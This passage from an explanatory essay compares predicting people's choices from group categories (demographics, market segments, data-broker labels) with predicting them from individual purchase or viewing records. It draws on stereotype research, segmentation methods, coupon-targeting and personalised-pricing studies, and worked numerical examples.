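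Later researchers disputed how general this neglect is. Gerd Gigerenzer, Wolfgang Hell and Hartmut Blank reported in 1988 that people gave base rates much more weight when they drew the descriptions from an urn themselves and so could see that the draw was random. Jonathan Koehler's *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996) argued that people seldom ignore base rates altogether, and that they weight them differently depending on how the task presents them. Outside the laboratory, it is also often unclear which base rate applies (the reference class problem).

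People often seem to stop relying on a person's social group quickly once they know something about that person. Anne Locksley and colleagues found in 1980 that a single description of assertive behaviour removed the effect of a person's sex on how assertive participants thought that person was. Joachim Krueger and Myron Rothbart (1988) found a more graded effect in predictions of aggressive behaviour. The person's group still affected predictions when participants knew of one relevant act, but not when the person had behaved in the same way consistently over time. A forecaster using partial pooling would behave in roughly the same way, since a single act is a very short record.

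Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard reviewed this literature in 1996 and concluded that information about the individual usually affects judgments much more than group membership does, though group membership still matters. In their account, people interpret all the information at once, so a stereotype can change the meaning of an ambiguous act. Observers may see the same shove as playful or violent depending on who gives it. Partial pooling has no equivalent effect, because it treats the record as fixed and adjusts only its weight. Rachel Rubinstein, Lee Jussim and Sean Stevens (2018) also found that people relied mainly on individual information and turned to stereotypes when they had little else.

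Research on rating scales suggests that these experiments understate the role of groups. Monica Biernat, Melvin Manis and Thomas Nelson showed in 1991 that such scales can hide stereotypes. A judge who rates a woman as "tall" may mean tall for a woman, and differences between groups that disappear on such a scale can reappear when people estimate in inches or dollars. Researchers who use only ratings may therefore wrongly conclude that group membership made no difference to people's judgments.

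Researchers have also studied real decisions. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names received callbacks 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for otherwise equivalent résumés with typically Black names.

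Employers who predicted well could still produce a gap of this kind, because partial pooling gives different estimates to two people with the same short record if their groups' averages really differ. Whether an employer may lawfully or fairly act on such a difference is a separate question. Under partial pooling, however, the gap should shrink as the individual evidence improves, and in this experiment it grew, from 2.3 percentage points for weaker résumés to 4.1 for stronger ones. A stronger résumé is not quite the same as a longer record, but this result is hard to explain as a sensible weighting of group and individual information.

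## Whether market segments contain different buyers

Under partial pooling, a category average helps more when the members of the category resemble one another. Nobody designed age bands or income brackets to predict purchases, but a seller can draw up its own groups, a practice called market segmentation.

Kotler, in *From Mass Marketing to Mass Customization*, traces the term "market segmentation" to a 1956 article by Wendell Smith, *Product differentiation and market segmentation as alternative marketing strategies*. The economists' theory of perfect competition assumed that buyers in a market were all alike, but Smith thought they usually differed. He wrote that a seller could use advertising to draw buyers with varied tastes towards one product, or adjust its products to those tastes. *Market Segmentation* (2012), a textbook chapter, gives the example of Coca-Cola, which varies the sweetness,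 fizz and package size of its drink from place to place.

According to Tuma, Decker and Scholz in *A survey of the challenges and pitfalls of cluster analysis application*, a good segmentation makes members of the same segment as similar as possible and those in different segments as different as possible. Most of the variance would then lie between segments. A seller also has to be able to tell which segment a customer belongs to, but the groups that are easiest to recognise are not usually the ones whose members behave most alike.

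### Ways of drawing segments

Demographic segments are easy to use because customers often give their age or sex on forms. Neighbourhood segments require only an address. PRIZM, which the American firm Claritas launched in the 1970s, sorts neighbourhoods into several dozen types by features such as income and housing, and sellers then treat everyone in a neighbourhood as belonging to its type. This ignores differences between neighbours, which are usually large.

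Russell Haley's *Benefit Segmentation* (1968) proposed grouping people by what they want from a product. In Haley's toothpaste example, some buyers worried about decay, some wanted white teeth, some cared about flavour, and some wanted a low price. Haley argued that segments exist because of these wants, whereas demographic attributes only describe the people in them. But a seller has to ask people what they want, and cannot ask everyone.

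Behavioural segments group people by what they have done, such as how much they buy or what they do on holiday. Assigning a customer to a segment requires a record of their behaviour, so new customers can't be assigned.

### Latent classes

Latent-class models also use behaviour, but they estimate the groups and the groups' preferences together. Kamakura and Russell (1989), in *A Probabilistic Choice Model for Market Segmentation and Elasticity Structure*, used one to divide buyers into segments that differ in which brands they prefer and how strongly they react to price. The classes are called "latent" because researchers don't observe them directly but infer them from buyers' choices.

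*Market Segmentation with Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (DeSarbo, Ramaswamy and Cohen, 1995) extended the method to experiments. In the study, 600 shoppers each saw sixteen imaginary shelves, with eight versions of a packaged food at varying prices, and picked one from every shelf. The products were diet and regular versions of national brands from two manufacturers, disguised as Alpha and Beta, along with a local brand and a new diet product that Beta was considering launching. Sixteen choices are too few to estimate one person's liking for every brand, so the model estimates the preferences of a few segments.

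Within segment s, the probability of choosing product j is

P(j | s) = exp(bⱼₛ + cₛ × priceⱼ) / Σₐ exp(bₐₛ + cₛ × priceₐ)

Here bⱼₛ is how much the segment likes product j apart from its price, cₛ is its reaction to price (normally negative), and the sum runs over all products on the shelf. A common way to fit such a model goes as follows:

1. Choose a number of segments, and start with a guess at the size and preferences of each.
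2. For each shopper, calculate how probable her choices would be if she belonged to each segment, and use Bayes' rule to turn the results into probabilities of membership.
3. Estimate each segment's preferences again, counting every shopper in proportion to her probability of belonging to it, and update the segment's size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.
5. Do all this for other numbers of segments, and compare the results on a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

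DeSarbo and colleagues' score favoured four segments. Their estimates imply the following choices at average prices.

| Segment | Share of shoppers | New Beta diet product | Other national diet brands | National regular brands | Local brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal to Beta | 24.2% | 60% | 32% | 6% | 2% |
| Diet | 34.5% | 41% | 54% | 3% | 2% |
| Regular | 34.5% | 19% | 20% | 56% | 5% |
| Local | 6.8% | 13% | 7% | 12% | 68% |

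These groups differ far more than groups A and B in the made-up shop. An average over all shoppers would not show, for example, that most of the new product's buyers would come from two segments and that the smallest segment has little interest in it.

The Bayes step is

P(s | her choices) = αₛLₛ / Σᵣ αᵣLᵣ

where αₛ is the segment's share of shoppers and Lₛ is the probability of her choices if she belongs to it. Suppose a shopper picks the new diet product from the first shelf. At average prices, she has a 41% chance of being in the Beta segment and a 39% chance of being in the diet segment, so one choice hardly separates them. If she then picks one of Alpha's diet brands, the diet segment's probability rises to 80% and the Beta segment's falls to 7%. After sixteen choices, most shoppers belonged almost certainly to one segment.

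A latent-class model can predict a buyer's choice by averaging the segments' predictions, weighted by her probability of belonging to each segment. Used this way, it is an individual-level model and resembles partial pooling, but with four averages instead of one. If the seller instead assigns each buyer to her most probable segment and treats everyone in it the same, it is using a category model, though the categories come from past choices.

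The segments improved the fit modestly. A model with a single set of preferences gives the chosen product a typical (geometric mean) probability of 16%, and the four-segment model gives it 22%. A random pick from the eight products would give it 12.5%. The 16% and 22% come from the same choices that DeSarbo and colleagues used to fit the models.

The method also works on records of real purchases. *A Segment-Level Model of Category Volume and Brand Choice* applies it to paper towel data and estimates that about 71% of households switch between brands. It took five segments to describe the switchers, and the two largest included very price-sensitive households.

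Kim, Menzefricke and Feinberg (2004) point out that a latent-class model assumes everyone in a class has the same preferences, although real tastes surely don't come in a few fixed types. They also cite studies that found at most minor practical differences between this approach and models that let tastes vary continuously. It may therefore matter little for prediction whether the segments exist.

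### Why clustering always returns segments

Whether segments exist matters more when a manager takes them for real groups of people. The most common method of finding segments in survey data, k-means clustering, cannot show that there are none, because it divides any data, even random numbers, into as many groups as the analyst chooses. The algorithm places one centre per group among the data points, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

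Segments can look distinct even when the data contain no separate groups. If customers' spending follows a single bell curve, splitting them at the average into heavy and light spenders still puts 64% of the variance between the two segments. High between-segment variance in the data used to create the segments is therefore no evidence that distinct groups exist. A fairer test is whether the segments predict something not used to create them, such as later purchases.

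Dolnicar and Leisch (2009), in *Evaluation of Structure and Reproducibility of Cluster Solutions Using the Bootstrap*, distinguish three situations, using imaginary customers who state how many features they want in a mobile phone and what they would pay:

- **Natural segments.** The customers form separate clumps, for example one that wants a cheap basic phone and one that wants an expensive advanced one. Almost any method finds them.
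- **Reproducible segments.** The customers form one long cloud from cheap and basic to expensive and advanced. There are no gaps, but repeated analyses cut the cloud in much the same places, at least for up to four segments.
- **Constructed segments.** The customers form a round cloud, and each analysis cuts it differently.

To find out which situation they are in, analysts can repeatedly resample the original respondents at random, with replacement, cluster each new sample, and measure how often two clusterings agree about which people belong together. If the agreement, corrected for chance, is close to 1 on the usual scale, the segments are at least reproducible.

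Dolnicar and Leisch looked for market segments in a survey of summer tourists in Austria. The 12,273 people with complete answers had said which of 22 activities they took part in, from horse riding (3%) to going for walks (93%). Dolnicar and Leisch found no natural segments. The only really stable division was into two groups, and it merely separated people who tended to tick "yes" from people who tended to tick "no". Another algorithm produced five fairly reproducible groups, which they recommended as the best available.

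Clustering produces segments even when the data contain no distinct ones. When Dolnicar and Leisch surveyed 198 marketing managers in 2007, more than two thirds believed otherwise, and 65% said they had difficulty interpreting segmentation results.

Dolnicar and Leisch still think that constructed segments are usually better than treating all customers alike. That is reasonable for product design, since a phone maker can sell a basic and an advanced model even if its customers vary continuously. But customers near a boundary between segments resemble customers just across it more than they resemble the typical member of their own segment, so a segment average predicts their behaviour poorly.

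### Whether rival brands have different buyers

In 1959, Franklin Evans compared owners of Fords and Chevrolets and found that their personalities and demographic attributes were only weakly related to which make they owned. Marketers, by contrast, often assume that competing brands appeal to different kinds of people.

Much larger comparisons have since found the same. *Market segmentation for competitive brands* (Hammond, Ehrenberg and Goodhardt, 1996) used consumer panel purchase records from four countries and more than 20 product categories, and found little difference in the demographics and lifestyles of rival brands' customers. *Competitive Brands User-Profiles Hardly Differ* (Ehrenberg, Long and Kennedy) compared about ten leading brands in each of some 40 industries, including Kodak, Agfa and Fuji in photographic film. *In 25 years, across 50 categories, user profiles for directly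 competing brands seldom differ* (Uncles, Kennedy and colleagues, 2012) extended the test to emerging markets, retailers' own brands and variants of the same brand, and confirmed the finding. Across 700 brands of packaged goods in more than 60 categories, user profiles also seldom change much over three to six years.

In *Is There Brand Segmentation?*, Kostadinova (2013) found only small differences between the users of different brands. She interviewed about 1,950 people in Bulgarian cities about seven product categories, then compared the percentage of each brand's users who had a given attribute with the percentage for the average brand. The typical gap was four percentage points for demographic and psychological attributes and three for lifestyle attributes. Her results for beer were typical, except for income.

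| Beer brand | Users interviewed | Men | Aged 20–29 | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zagorka | 334 | 51% | 22% | 41% | 8% |
| Shumensko | 311 | 55% | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Kamenitza | 307 | 55% | 23% | 38% | 5% |
| Ariana | 263 | 55% | 19% | 48% | 6% |
| Tuborg | 150 | 53% | 27% | 29% | 22% |
| Heineken | 142 | 52% | 29% | 20% | 20% |
| Becks | 120 | 56% | 28% | 35% | 7% |

Some of these gaps must be sampling noise. With 120 users, a percentage near 50% has a standard error of 4.6 points, so chance alone would produce a typical gap of more than three points between brands with identical customers.

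Income is an exception. Tuborg and Heineken, both foreign brands, have more high-income and fewer low-income users than the local brands. Heineken accounts for about 19% of high-income people's mentions of these seven brands, compared with 5% of low-income people's. Even so, income helps little in guessing which brand someone drinks. Always guessing Zagorka would match 20.5% of all mentions, while guessing the most-mentioned brand in each income group would match 21.2%.

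Kostadinova found a few other differences, mostly between brands at different prices or from different countries. Volkswagen and Opel owners were more cautious than Peugeot owners, but she attributes this to the Volkswagens on Bulgarian roads being older and cheaper than the Peugeots. On her account, differences between brands' customers usually reflect a familiar division of the market by price.

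### Who buys the product at all

Rival brands can have similar buyers even when people who buy that type of product differ greatly from people who don't. Fennell, Allenby and colleagues (2003), in *The Effectiveness of Demographic and Psychographic Variables*, tested a long list of demographic and psychological attributes. The attributes predicted whether people used a product, but did not help predict which brand they preferred, because they had the same relationship with the use of every brand.

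Having a baby can strongly predict whether a household will buy a given brand of nappies without predicting whether it will choose that brand over another. Suppose that 90% of households with a baby buy nappies, that 2% of other households do, and that two brands with identical customer profiles each get half the buyers. A household with a baby then has a 45% chance of buying each brand, and any other household has a 1% chance.

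Similar profiles also do not show that all buyers want the same thing. The shoppers DeSarbo and colleagues studied differed greatly in which products they chose, and such differences need not follow age, sex or income. Kostadinova concludes that companies can aim at the mass market instead of restricting themselves to particular segments. Her data support a narrower conclusion, that a brand gains little by targeting a particular demographic group among people who already buy the product.

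### People with the wrong label

A category can predict badly because its members differ from one another, or because many of the people in it do not belong there. Online advertisers face the second problem when they buy categories from data brokers, which collect browsing records and sell profiles of the people behind them. A broker may predict the demographic label itself from behaviour, for example by classifying someone who visits make-up sites as a woman, or someone who reads about retirement as old.

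Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery*, checked brokers' labels against what members of a survey panel had said about themselves. The table shows the average share of people who fitted their label.

| Label | Correct | Share of the population who fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Male, aged 25 to 54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Male | 42.3% | 50% |
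| Aged 18 to 24 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |

An advertiser who bought "male, 25 to 54" would on average have done slightly better by showing the advertisement at random. Brokers' accuracy for that label ranged from 12.3% to 42.4%. The age labels generally beat chance. All three interest labels did too, perhaps because an interest in sport shows more directly in browsing than a person's sex does.

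The comparison with chance is rougher than it looks in the table. The population shares describe internet users or the general public, not the panel. If the panel had more women than men, 42.3% could be no worse than chance for "male". The baseline for interest in travel is the share of Australians with a passport. The baseline for fitness is the share who exercise enough for their health, but panel members counted as interested if they said they liked fitness content. The gains for interests could therefore be larger or smaller than they appear.

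Shared devices explain some of the errors. The label "male" was right 51.4% of the time in households without children and 37.2% in households with them, where more people are likely to use the same computer. Neumann and Tucker, in *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, also found that brokers' profiles were more often right for people who were richer or better educated, or who owned their home.

Software that chooses websites and data sources can do much better than the brokers' labels alone. In a test campaign in Australia, six advertising platforms tried to reach men aged 25 to 54. On average, 59% of the advertisements reached them, with a range from 40% to 72%. Neumann and colleagues could not explain the difference, though they suggest that the two tests' different samples might play a part.

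In *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2023) found that none of five bought segments contained detectably more of a technology company's target buyers than a random sample did, even though bought data should have more room to help with rarer groups, which are harder to find by chance. The company wanted to advertise to people who help decide which IT products their employers buy. The researchers surveyed 1,249 people from the segments and 600 random visitors to the same group of websites and apps. Among the random visitors, 16% had at least some responsibility for IT purchases. The figures were 18.2% and 16.1% in the two segments that brokers had compiled from lists of named people, and between 9.4% and 11.0% in the three that brokers had inferred statistically.

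The lists gave the wrong job or location for most people, which was part of the problem. Errors in matching named people to their web browsers appear to have contributed too. Selecting visitors by demographic information that publishers collected directly from them, or by what they read, found IT decision-makers better than either the bought segments or random selection. The random visitors were an imperfect control group, because half of them used browsers that block the tracking on which the bought segments depend, compared with 7% to 28% in the segments. The two groups therefore probably differed in other ways too.

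The made-up shop shows how mislabelling differs from variation within a category. With perfect labels, the category model is right 60% of the time. If a broker supplies the labels and 20% of each group gets the wrong one, the customers labelled A buy the own brand on 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 56% of trips, and accuracy falls to the same figure. In general, if a fraction a of the labels is correct, the gap between the two labelled groups is multiplied by 2a − 1, and the variance that the label explains is multiplied by (2a − 1)². Here the label's share of the variance in a single choice falls from 4% to 1.4%.

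Better labels could restore the missing four points of accuracy, but could not raise accuracy above 60%. If a campaign fails with bought labels, the category itself may still be useful.

### Groups built from viewing

Netflix states that its recommendations use no demographic information such as age or gender. It predicts what a member will enjoy from what that member has watched and rated, from members with similar tastes, and from facts about each title, such as its genre and actors. It also uses the time of day, the member's preferred languages and the device. *Netflix says Geography, Age, and Gender Are ‘Garbage’ for Predicting Taste* (Morris, 2016) quotes Todd Yellin, a Netflix executive, as saying, "Geography, age, and gender? We put that in the garbage heap." Netflix instead grouped viewers by taste, so that someone in New Orleans could be in the same cluster as someone in New Delhi.

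A taste cluster is still a group, but a member's place in it depends on her own record, as with latent classes. New members have no record, so Netflix asks them to choose a few titles they like, and those who skip this step start with a varied selection of popular titles. What members watch then overrides those first choices, and recent viewing counts for more than old viewing, which makes sense if tastes change.

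Netflix published no comparison with a system that also uses age, gender or country, so its practice shows the company's preference but not how much accuracy demographics would add. The language setting may also carry some of the information that country would. Morris cites as evidence that 90% of anime viewing on Netflix took place outside Japan, but this figure is hard to interpret without the share of members who lived in Japan. If Japan had 3% of Netflix's members and 10% of the anime viewing, the average member there would have watched more than three times as much anime as the average member elsewhere, and country would have helped predict what a new member with no viewing history would watch.

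## Targeting customers by demographics or by purchase history

Netflix has to predict what each member will enjoy, while a shop that sends out coupons has to predict how much a discount would change each customer's behaviour, because it loses money on every coupon that goes to someone who would have paid full price.

### Who should get a coupon

Suppose the made-up shop also sells mayonnaise. It pays $2 for a jar, charges $5, and is considering coupons for $2 off. A coupon cuts the profit on a jar from $3 to $1, so it pays only if it more than triples the customer's chance of buying. In general, a coupon is worth sending when

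q₁ × (p − d − c) > q₀ × (p − c)

where p is the full price, d is the discount, c is what the jar costs the shop, and q₀ and q₁ are the customer's chances of buying without and with the coupon.

Suppose half of the shop's households are steady buyers, who ignore the price, and the other half are bargain hunters, who rarely buy at full price.

| Household | Chance of buying at $5 | Chance of buying at $3 | Profit per 100 trips, no coupons | Profit per 100 trips, coupons |
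|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady buyer | 4% | 4% | $12 | $4 |
| Bargain hunter | 1% | 16% | $3 | $16 |

The shop earns an average of $7.50 per 100 trips if it sends no coupons, $10 if it sends them to everybody (a blanket coupon), and $14 if it sends them only to bargain hunters. If the jar is on offer on one trip in five, both kinds of household buy it on 4% of trips, so the shop can't tell them apart by how often they buy and has to know what price they paid.

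A demographic attribute helps only if it separates bargain hunters from other customers well enough to change a decision. Suppose that half of the households are large families, and that 60% of these and 40% of the smaller households are bargain hunters. Coupons then raise profit per 100 trips from $6.60 to $11.20 for large families and from $8.40 to $8.80 for smaller households. The shop would send coupons to everybody and earn an average of $10 per 100 trips, the same as without knowing household size. If the shares were 70% and 30%, it would earn more by sending coupons only to large families, but its average profit would rise only to $10.85.

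### What a single purchase is worth

Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby (1996), in *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing*, valued different kinds of data by estimating how much revenue coupons would bring in if a marketer had only that data. They compared demographics, a long purchase history that included the prices and promotions each household faced, a history of product choices without that information, and the current purchase alone.

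Coupons based on even a single purchase brought in 50% more net revenue than a blanket coupon. Fairly short purchase histories raised the gain to 2.5 times that of a blanket coupon. The most popular electronic coupon systems of the time used just one purchase to decide which coupon to issue, so their operators were missing much of the possible revenue.

Demographics were far less useful than purchase history. Islam and colleagues report that Rossi and colleagues found demographics explained only 7% of the variation in households' price sensitivity. In the made-up shop, the category explained 20% of the variance in customers' personal rates, so real demographics were a worse guide to price sensitivity than the invented groups are to brand choice.

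These revenue figures come from the same demand model that chose the coupons. If that model exaggerates how strongly a household reacts to price, it assigns too many coupons and also overestimates what they earn. A fair comparison needs a measure of profit that does not depend on the model.

### Fifteen months of mayonnaise

Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal (2021), in *Optimal Price Targeting*, built such a measure and used it to compare ten models for deciding which households should get a coupon that lowers the price of Hellmann's mayonnaise from $4.79 to $3.00. Their data cover 581 households in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, which made almost 96,000 trips to four grocery stores over 22 months. Smith and colleagues fitted the models to the first 15 months and measured profits in the last seven.

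Their best model was a hierarchical one, which starts from demographics and revises the result with purchases. It gives household i's probability of choosing brand j on a particular trip as

P(j) = exp(xⱼ · ψᵢ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(xₖ · ψᵢ))

Here xⱼ lists the brand, its price that day, and whether the store was advertising or displaying it. The weights ψᵢ describe how much household i cares about each of these, and the 1 stands for buying no mayonnaise. The formula resembles that of a latent-class model, but each household has its own weights instead of sharing them with the rest of its segment.

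The model then assumes that the weights vary between households as

ψᵢ ~ N(Δzᵢ, V)

where zᵢ is the household's demographics, Δzᵢ is the average set of weights for households with those demographics, and V is how much such households differ. For a household with no purchase record, Δzᵢ is the best available estimate. With each trip, partial pooling moves the estimate towards whatever weights would make the household's actual choices likely.

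In the made-up shop, purchases can quickly outweigh demographics. Suppose one household's demographics give it a 20% chance of being a bargain hunter, and another's give it a 50% chance. Each makes 100 trips, 80 when jars are at full price and 20 when they are discounted, and buys three jars, all at the discount. That record is about 78 times as likely for a bargain hunter as for a steady buyer, so the probabilities rise to 95% and 99%. Both households should get coupons, and their demographics no longer affect that decision.

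To estimate profits without relying on any demand model, Smith and colleagues counted only the trips on which the actual price happened to equal the price that a model would have assigned to that household. They then scaled up the profits on those trips to make up for the ones they had left out. For a household with T trips, the estimated profit per trip is

(1/T) × Σ (profit on each matching trip) / e

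where e is the probability that a household meets that price on any trip. Suppose that a household made ten trips, eight at full price and two at the discount, so e is 0.8 for the full price and 0.2 for the discount. If it bought one jar at each price, with the made-up shop's margins of $3 and $1, the full price earns 3/0.8/10, or about 38 cents a trip, and the discount earns 1/0.2/10, or 50 cents. A coupon is the better choice for this household.

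The method works only if stores do not time their discounts to match demand. Smith and colleagues therefore kept only weeks in which no rival brand was on promotion. They also checked that customers' characteristics, rivals' prices and the month did not predict when Hellmann's was on discount.

| Who gets a coupon | Profit per 100 customers |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $5.50 |
| Everybody | $6.45 |
| Households chosen by seven machine-learning models, 5 demographic variables | $4.47 to $5.87 |
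| The same models, 15 demographic variables | $5.50 to $6.57 |
| The same models, 15 demographic variables and purchase history | $6.33 to $7.41 |
| Households chosen by the hierarchical model, 5 demographic variables and purchases | $7.53 |

With income, family size and three other basic variables, all seven machine-learning models did worse than sending everyone a coupon, and four did worse than sending no coupons. With ten more attributes, including age, education and the number of cats, dogs and televisions, three models did better than sending everyone a coupon, but by 2% at most. With purchase history, six of the seven did better than sending everyone a coupon, by about 10% to 15%.

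Demographics added almost nothing to profit once a model had a household's purchase history. When Smith and colleagues removed all 15 demographic variables from the machine-learning models, profits rose in five of the seven, usually by very little. Adding the ten extra demographic attributes to the hierarchical model lowered its profit from $7.53 to $7.48. The share of a household's purchases made at a discount mattered most. The hierarchical model was 78 percentage points more likely to assign a coupon to a household that always bought at a discount than to an otherwise similar one that never did.

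The average household bought mayonnaise only three or four times in the 15 months of records, but it also made more than 100 trips without buying any, which carry information about price sensitivity too. Somewhat older records also worked, as the machine-learning models earned between $6.30 and $7.18 when Smith and colleagues summarised purchases from the year before the 15 months.

The standard errors are around $0.40, so the hierarchical model's lead over the best machine-learning models could be due to chance. The study also includes only households that bought mayonnaise at least three times, which favours purchase history. The profit measure does not account for stockpiling. A household that stocks up with a coupon may skip a later full-price purchase, which would make coupons look more profitable than they are.

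### Why better predictions did not bring more profit

Smith and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well a model predicted purchases and how much profit its coupons made. They scored each model by the average probability it had given to what customers did, and the correlation between this score and profit was −0.08. With log-likelihood, another standard measure of fit, the correlation was 0.08. A random forest that used only the five basic demographic variables had the highest average probability, 0.941, but its coupons earned $5.24, less than sending none.

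All the scores lay between 0.925 and 0.941, because customers bought no mayonnaise on 96% of their trips. The score mostly reflects how confidently a model predicts no purchase on those trips. Predicting with certainty that nobody would ever buy mayonnaise would score about 0.96, higher than any of the models, but would not help decide who should get a coupon.

The made-up shop has the same problem. A model that gives every household a 4% chance of buying on every trip scores 0.923, while a model that includes each household's exact response to price scores 0.927. But the first model predicts the same sales at any price, so a shop using it would send no coupons and would earn $7.50 per 100 trips, compared with $14 using the second.

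Giving purchases more weight when fitting the machine-learning models lowered profits in most cases. Smith and colleagues tested this by refitting the models to data rebalanced so that half of the trips ended in a purchase. They recommend choosing a model by the profit its decisions would earn.

The same gap between prediction and decision appears in online advertising. In *The Privacy–Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization*, Mosaffa and Rafieian (2026) studied 10.3 million advertisements that a platform in a large Asian country showed to about 439,000 app users over ten days in 2015. The platform chose advertisements partly at random, so Mosaffa and Rafieian could estimate how many clicks other ways of choosing them would have brought, using much the same method as Smith and colleagues.

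| What the model uses | AUC for predicting clicks | Increase in clicks from choosing ads with it |
|---|---|---|
| Context, such as the app and time of day | 0.720 | 20.4% |
| Context and the user's location | 0.722 | 28.7% |
| Context and the user's past ads and clicks | 0.809 | 30.3% |
| All of these | 0.812 | 41.5% |

Past behaviour improves AUC a great deal and location does not improve it, but the two are about equally useful for getting clicks. This is probably because a user's past behaviour shows how readily she clicks on advertisements in general, which greatly improves predictions but does not help the platform decide which advertisement to show her.

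### A segment rule against individual targeting

A company can make everybody the same offer, decide separately for each customer, or apply a simple rule to groups. In *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, Zhang (2025) measures how much profit a simple rule sacrifices, using an experiment in which an American electronics retailer mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 customers before Christmas 2003. The data include about 150 variables on what each customer had bought from the retailer, when, and for how much.

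Zhang looked for the most profitable rule that a shop assistant could explain in a sentence. The best rule with three conditions was to send a coupon to customers who had bought a lot at Christmas over the previous two years but had not spent much in spring, and to those who had spent little during the last holiday promotion.

| Who gets the coupon | Expected profit per customer |
|---|---|
| Everybody | $2.42 |
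| Customers who fit the three-condition rule | about $2.80 |
| Customers chosen individually by a neural network | $3.03 |

The rule achieved a little over 60% of individual targeting's gain over a blanket mailing. It also did as well as two other individual-level methods, which earned $2.70 and $2.78. The neural network and the rule each picked about 18% of customers, though not all the same ones.

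This is evidence for segments built from past purchases. The rule does not use age, income or family size. Only 3.6% of customers bought anything that December, so the profit estimates depend on fairly few purchases, even though the experiment was large.

### The strongest case for demographics

Most of the research that found demographics useless used simple regressions, which usually assume that each attribute has a straight-line effect. But purchases of some foods rise with income and then fall, and age may matter for one sex but not the other. Islam and colleagues tested whether demographics predict better when a model can find such patterns. They compared seven machine-learning methods with logistic regression at predicting who would buy in six grocery categories, using purchase data on more than 7,000 panel members. The machine-learning methods were 20% to 33% more accurate on held-out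 data.

Islam and colleagues did not compare demographics with purchase history, so their result does not contradict the mayonnaise study. With 15 demographic variables, five of the seven machine-learning models in the mayonnaise study also earned more than a plain logit model, which made $5.77 per 100 customers. Most of the machine-learning models still earned less than a blanket coupon.

Islam and colleagues argue for demographics partly on cost. Household demographic data is now cheap in many countries, so a seller should compare what purchase records add with what they cost. In the mayonnaise study, the best targeting earned about one cent more per customer per trip than a blanket coupon. At 90 trips a year, that is roughly a dollar per household from one brand. A shop with a loyalty card already has the records and should use them, but a dollar may not cover the cost for a manufacturer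 that has to buy them.

The case for using demographics is also stronger when purchase records are too short to be useful or do not exist, as with completely new products. A new brand in an existing category poses a similar problem if it differs enough from its rivals, because past purchases of those rivals are a weaker guide to who will want it.

Demographics can also help predict purchases of expensive durable goods, because people buy these too rarely to build up much purchase history. Feit, Beltramo and Feinberg (2010), in *Reality Check*, predicted which minivans people would buy by combining data on real sales with survey experiments in which people chose between hypothetical vehicles. Their model predicted held-out purchases better than one without demographic variables. Islam and colleagues also cite research by Sun and Morwitz on cars and personal computers, in which occupation,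 income and type of home helped explain why people's stated intentions differed from what they eventually bought.

A car buyer might have only one or two earlier purchases on record, made years ago when the family was a different size. By the break-even rule, a record that short should predict less accurately than a good category average unless buyers within a category differ enormously. But none of these studies compared demographics with a long purchase record, and the electronics retailer's experience suggests that such records can be useful for durable goods too, if they include everything a customer has bought from the shop.

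### Customers with no record

Marketers face the same difficulty with new customers as with new products, and call it the **cold start** problem. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) reports two experiments on this problem with ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee to find job candidates. The customers were small businesses that had reached the payment page for the first time, so ZipRecruiter knew only what they had entered when registering, such as their state, the type of job, and the benefits offered.

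In the first experiment, in 2015, each of 7,867 businesses saw a randomly chosen price between $19 and $399. Of those businesses, 24% subscribed at the usual price of $99 and 11% at $399. Dubé and Misra used the results to estimate how price sensitivity varied with twelve of the registration answers. They calculated that the best single price was $327 and the best personalised prices ranged from $126 to more than $6,000. ZipRecruiter capped the personalised prices at $499 and chose $249 as its single price for the next test.

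The second experiment assigned new businesses at random to one of three pricing schemes.

| Price offered | Share who subscribed | Revenue per business |
|---|---|---|
| $99 | 23% | $22.57 |
| $249 | 15% | $37.79 |
| Personalised, up to $499 | 15% | $41.59 |

Most of the gain came from charging everybody more. Personalised prices added another 10%, although the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.069). Dubé and Misra put the probability that personalised prices earn more than a uniform price of $249 at 87%. A ride-hailing study summarised in Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* found that personalised prices raised profits by about 8% over a uniform price, but in a simulation rather than a live test. According to Chicago Booth's *Data Privacy Is for the Privileged*, Misra became an adviser to ZipRecruiter after the experiment.

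ZipRecruiter's personalised prices come from a category model, so they show that a company can profit from using categories to set prices for customers with no purchase history. Dubé and Misra also calculated prices from 62 combinations of the answers and estimated that every combination would earn more than a uniform price. But the full set of answers yielded only about 30% of the profit that ZipRecruiter could have made if it had known exactly what each business was willing to pay, because the answers did not reveal all the differences between businesses.

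Demographics have done much worse elsewhere. Dubé and Misra cite an estimate by Shiller that tailoring Netflix's prices to demographics alone would raise its profits by 0.8%. The difference is probably because the job a business wants to fill and the benefits it can afford directly affect what a recruitment service is worth to it, whereas a person's age or income is only loosely related to how much they want to watch films.

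The faster a customer's record builds up, the sooner the cold start ends. Mosaffa and Rafieian divided app users by how many advertisements they had already seen. For the first one or two advertisements, nearly all the gain from targeting came from location and almost none from the user's past behaviour. Up to about 25, using location and behaviour together raised clicks by more than the sum of their separate gains. After that, location added little, probably because it had mainly been a proxy for income and tastes, which the user's own behaviour had begun to reveal.

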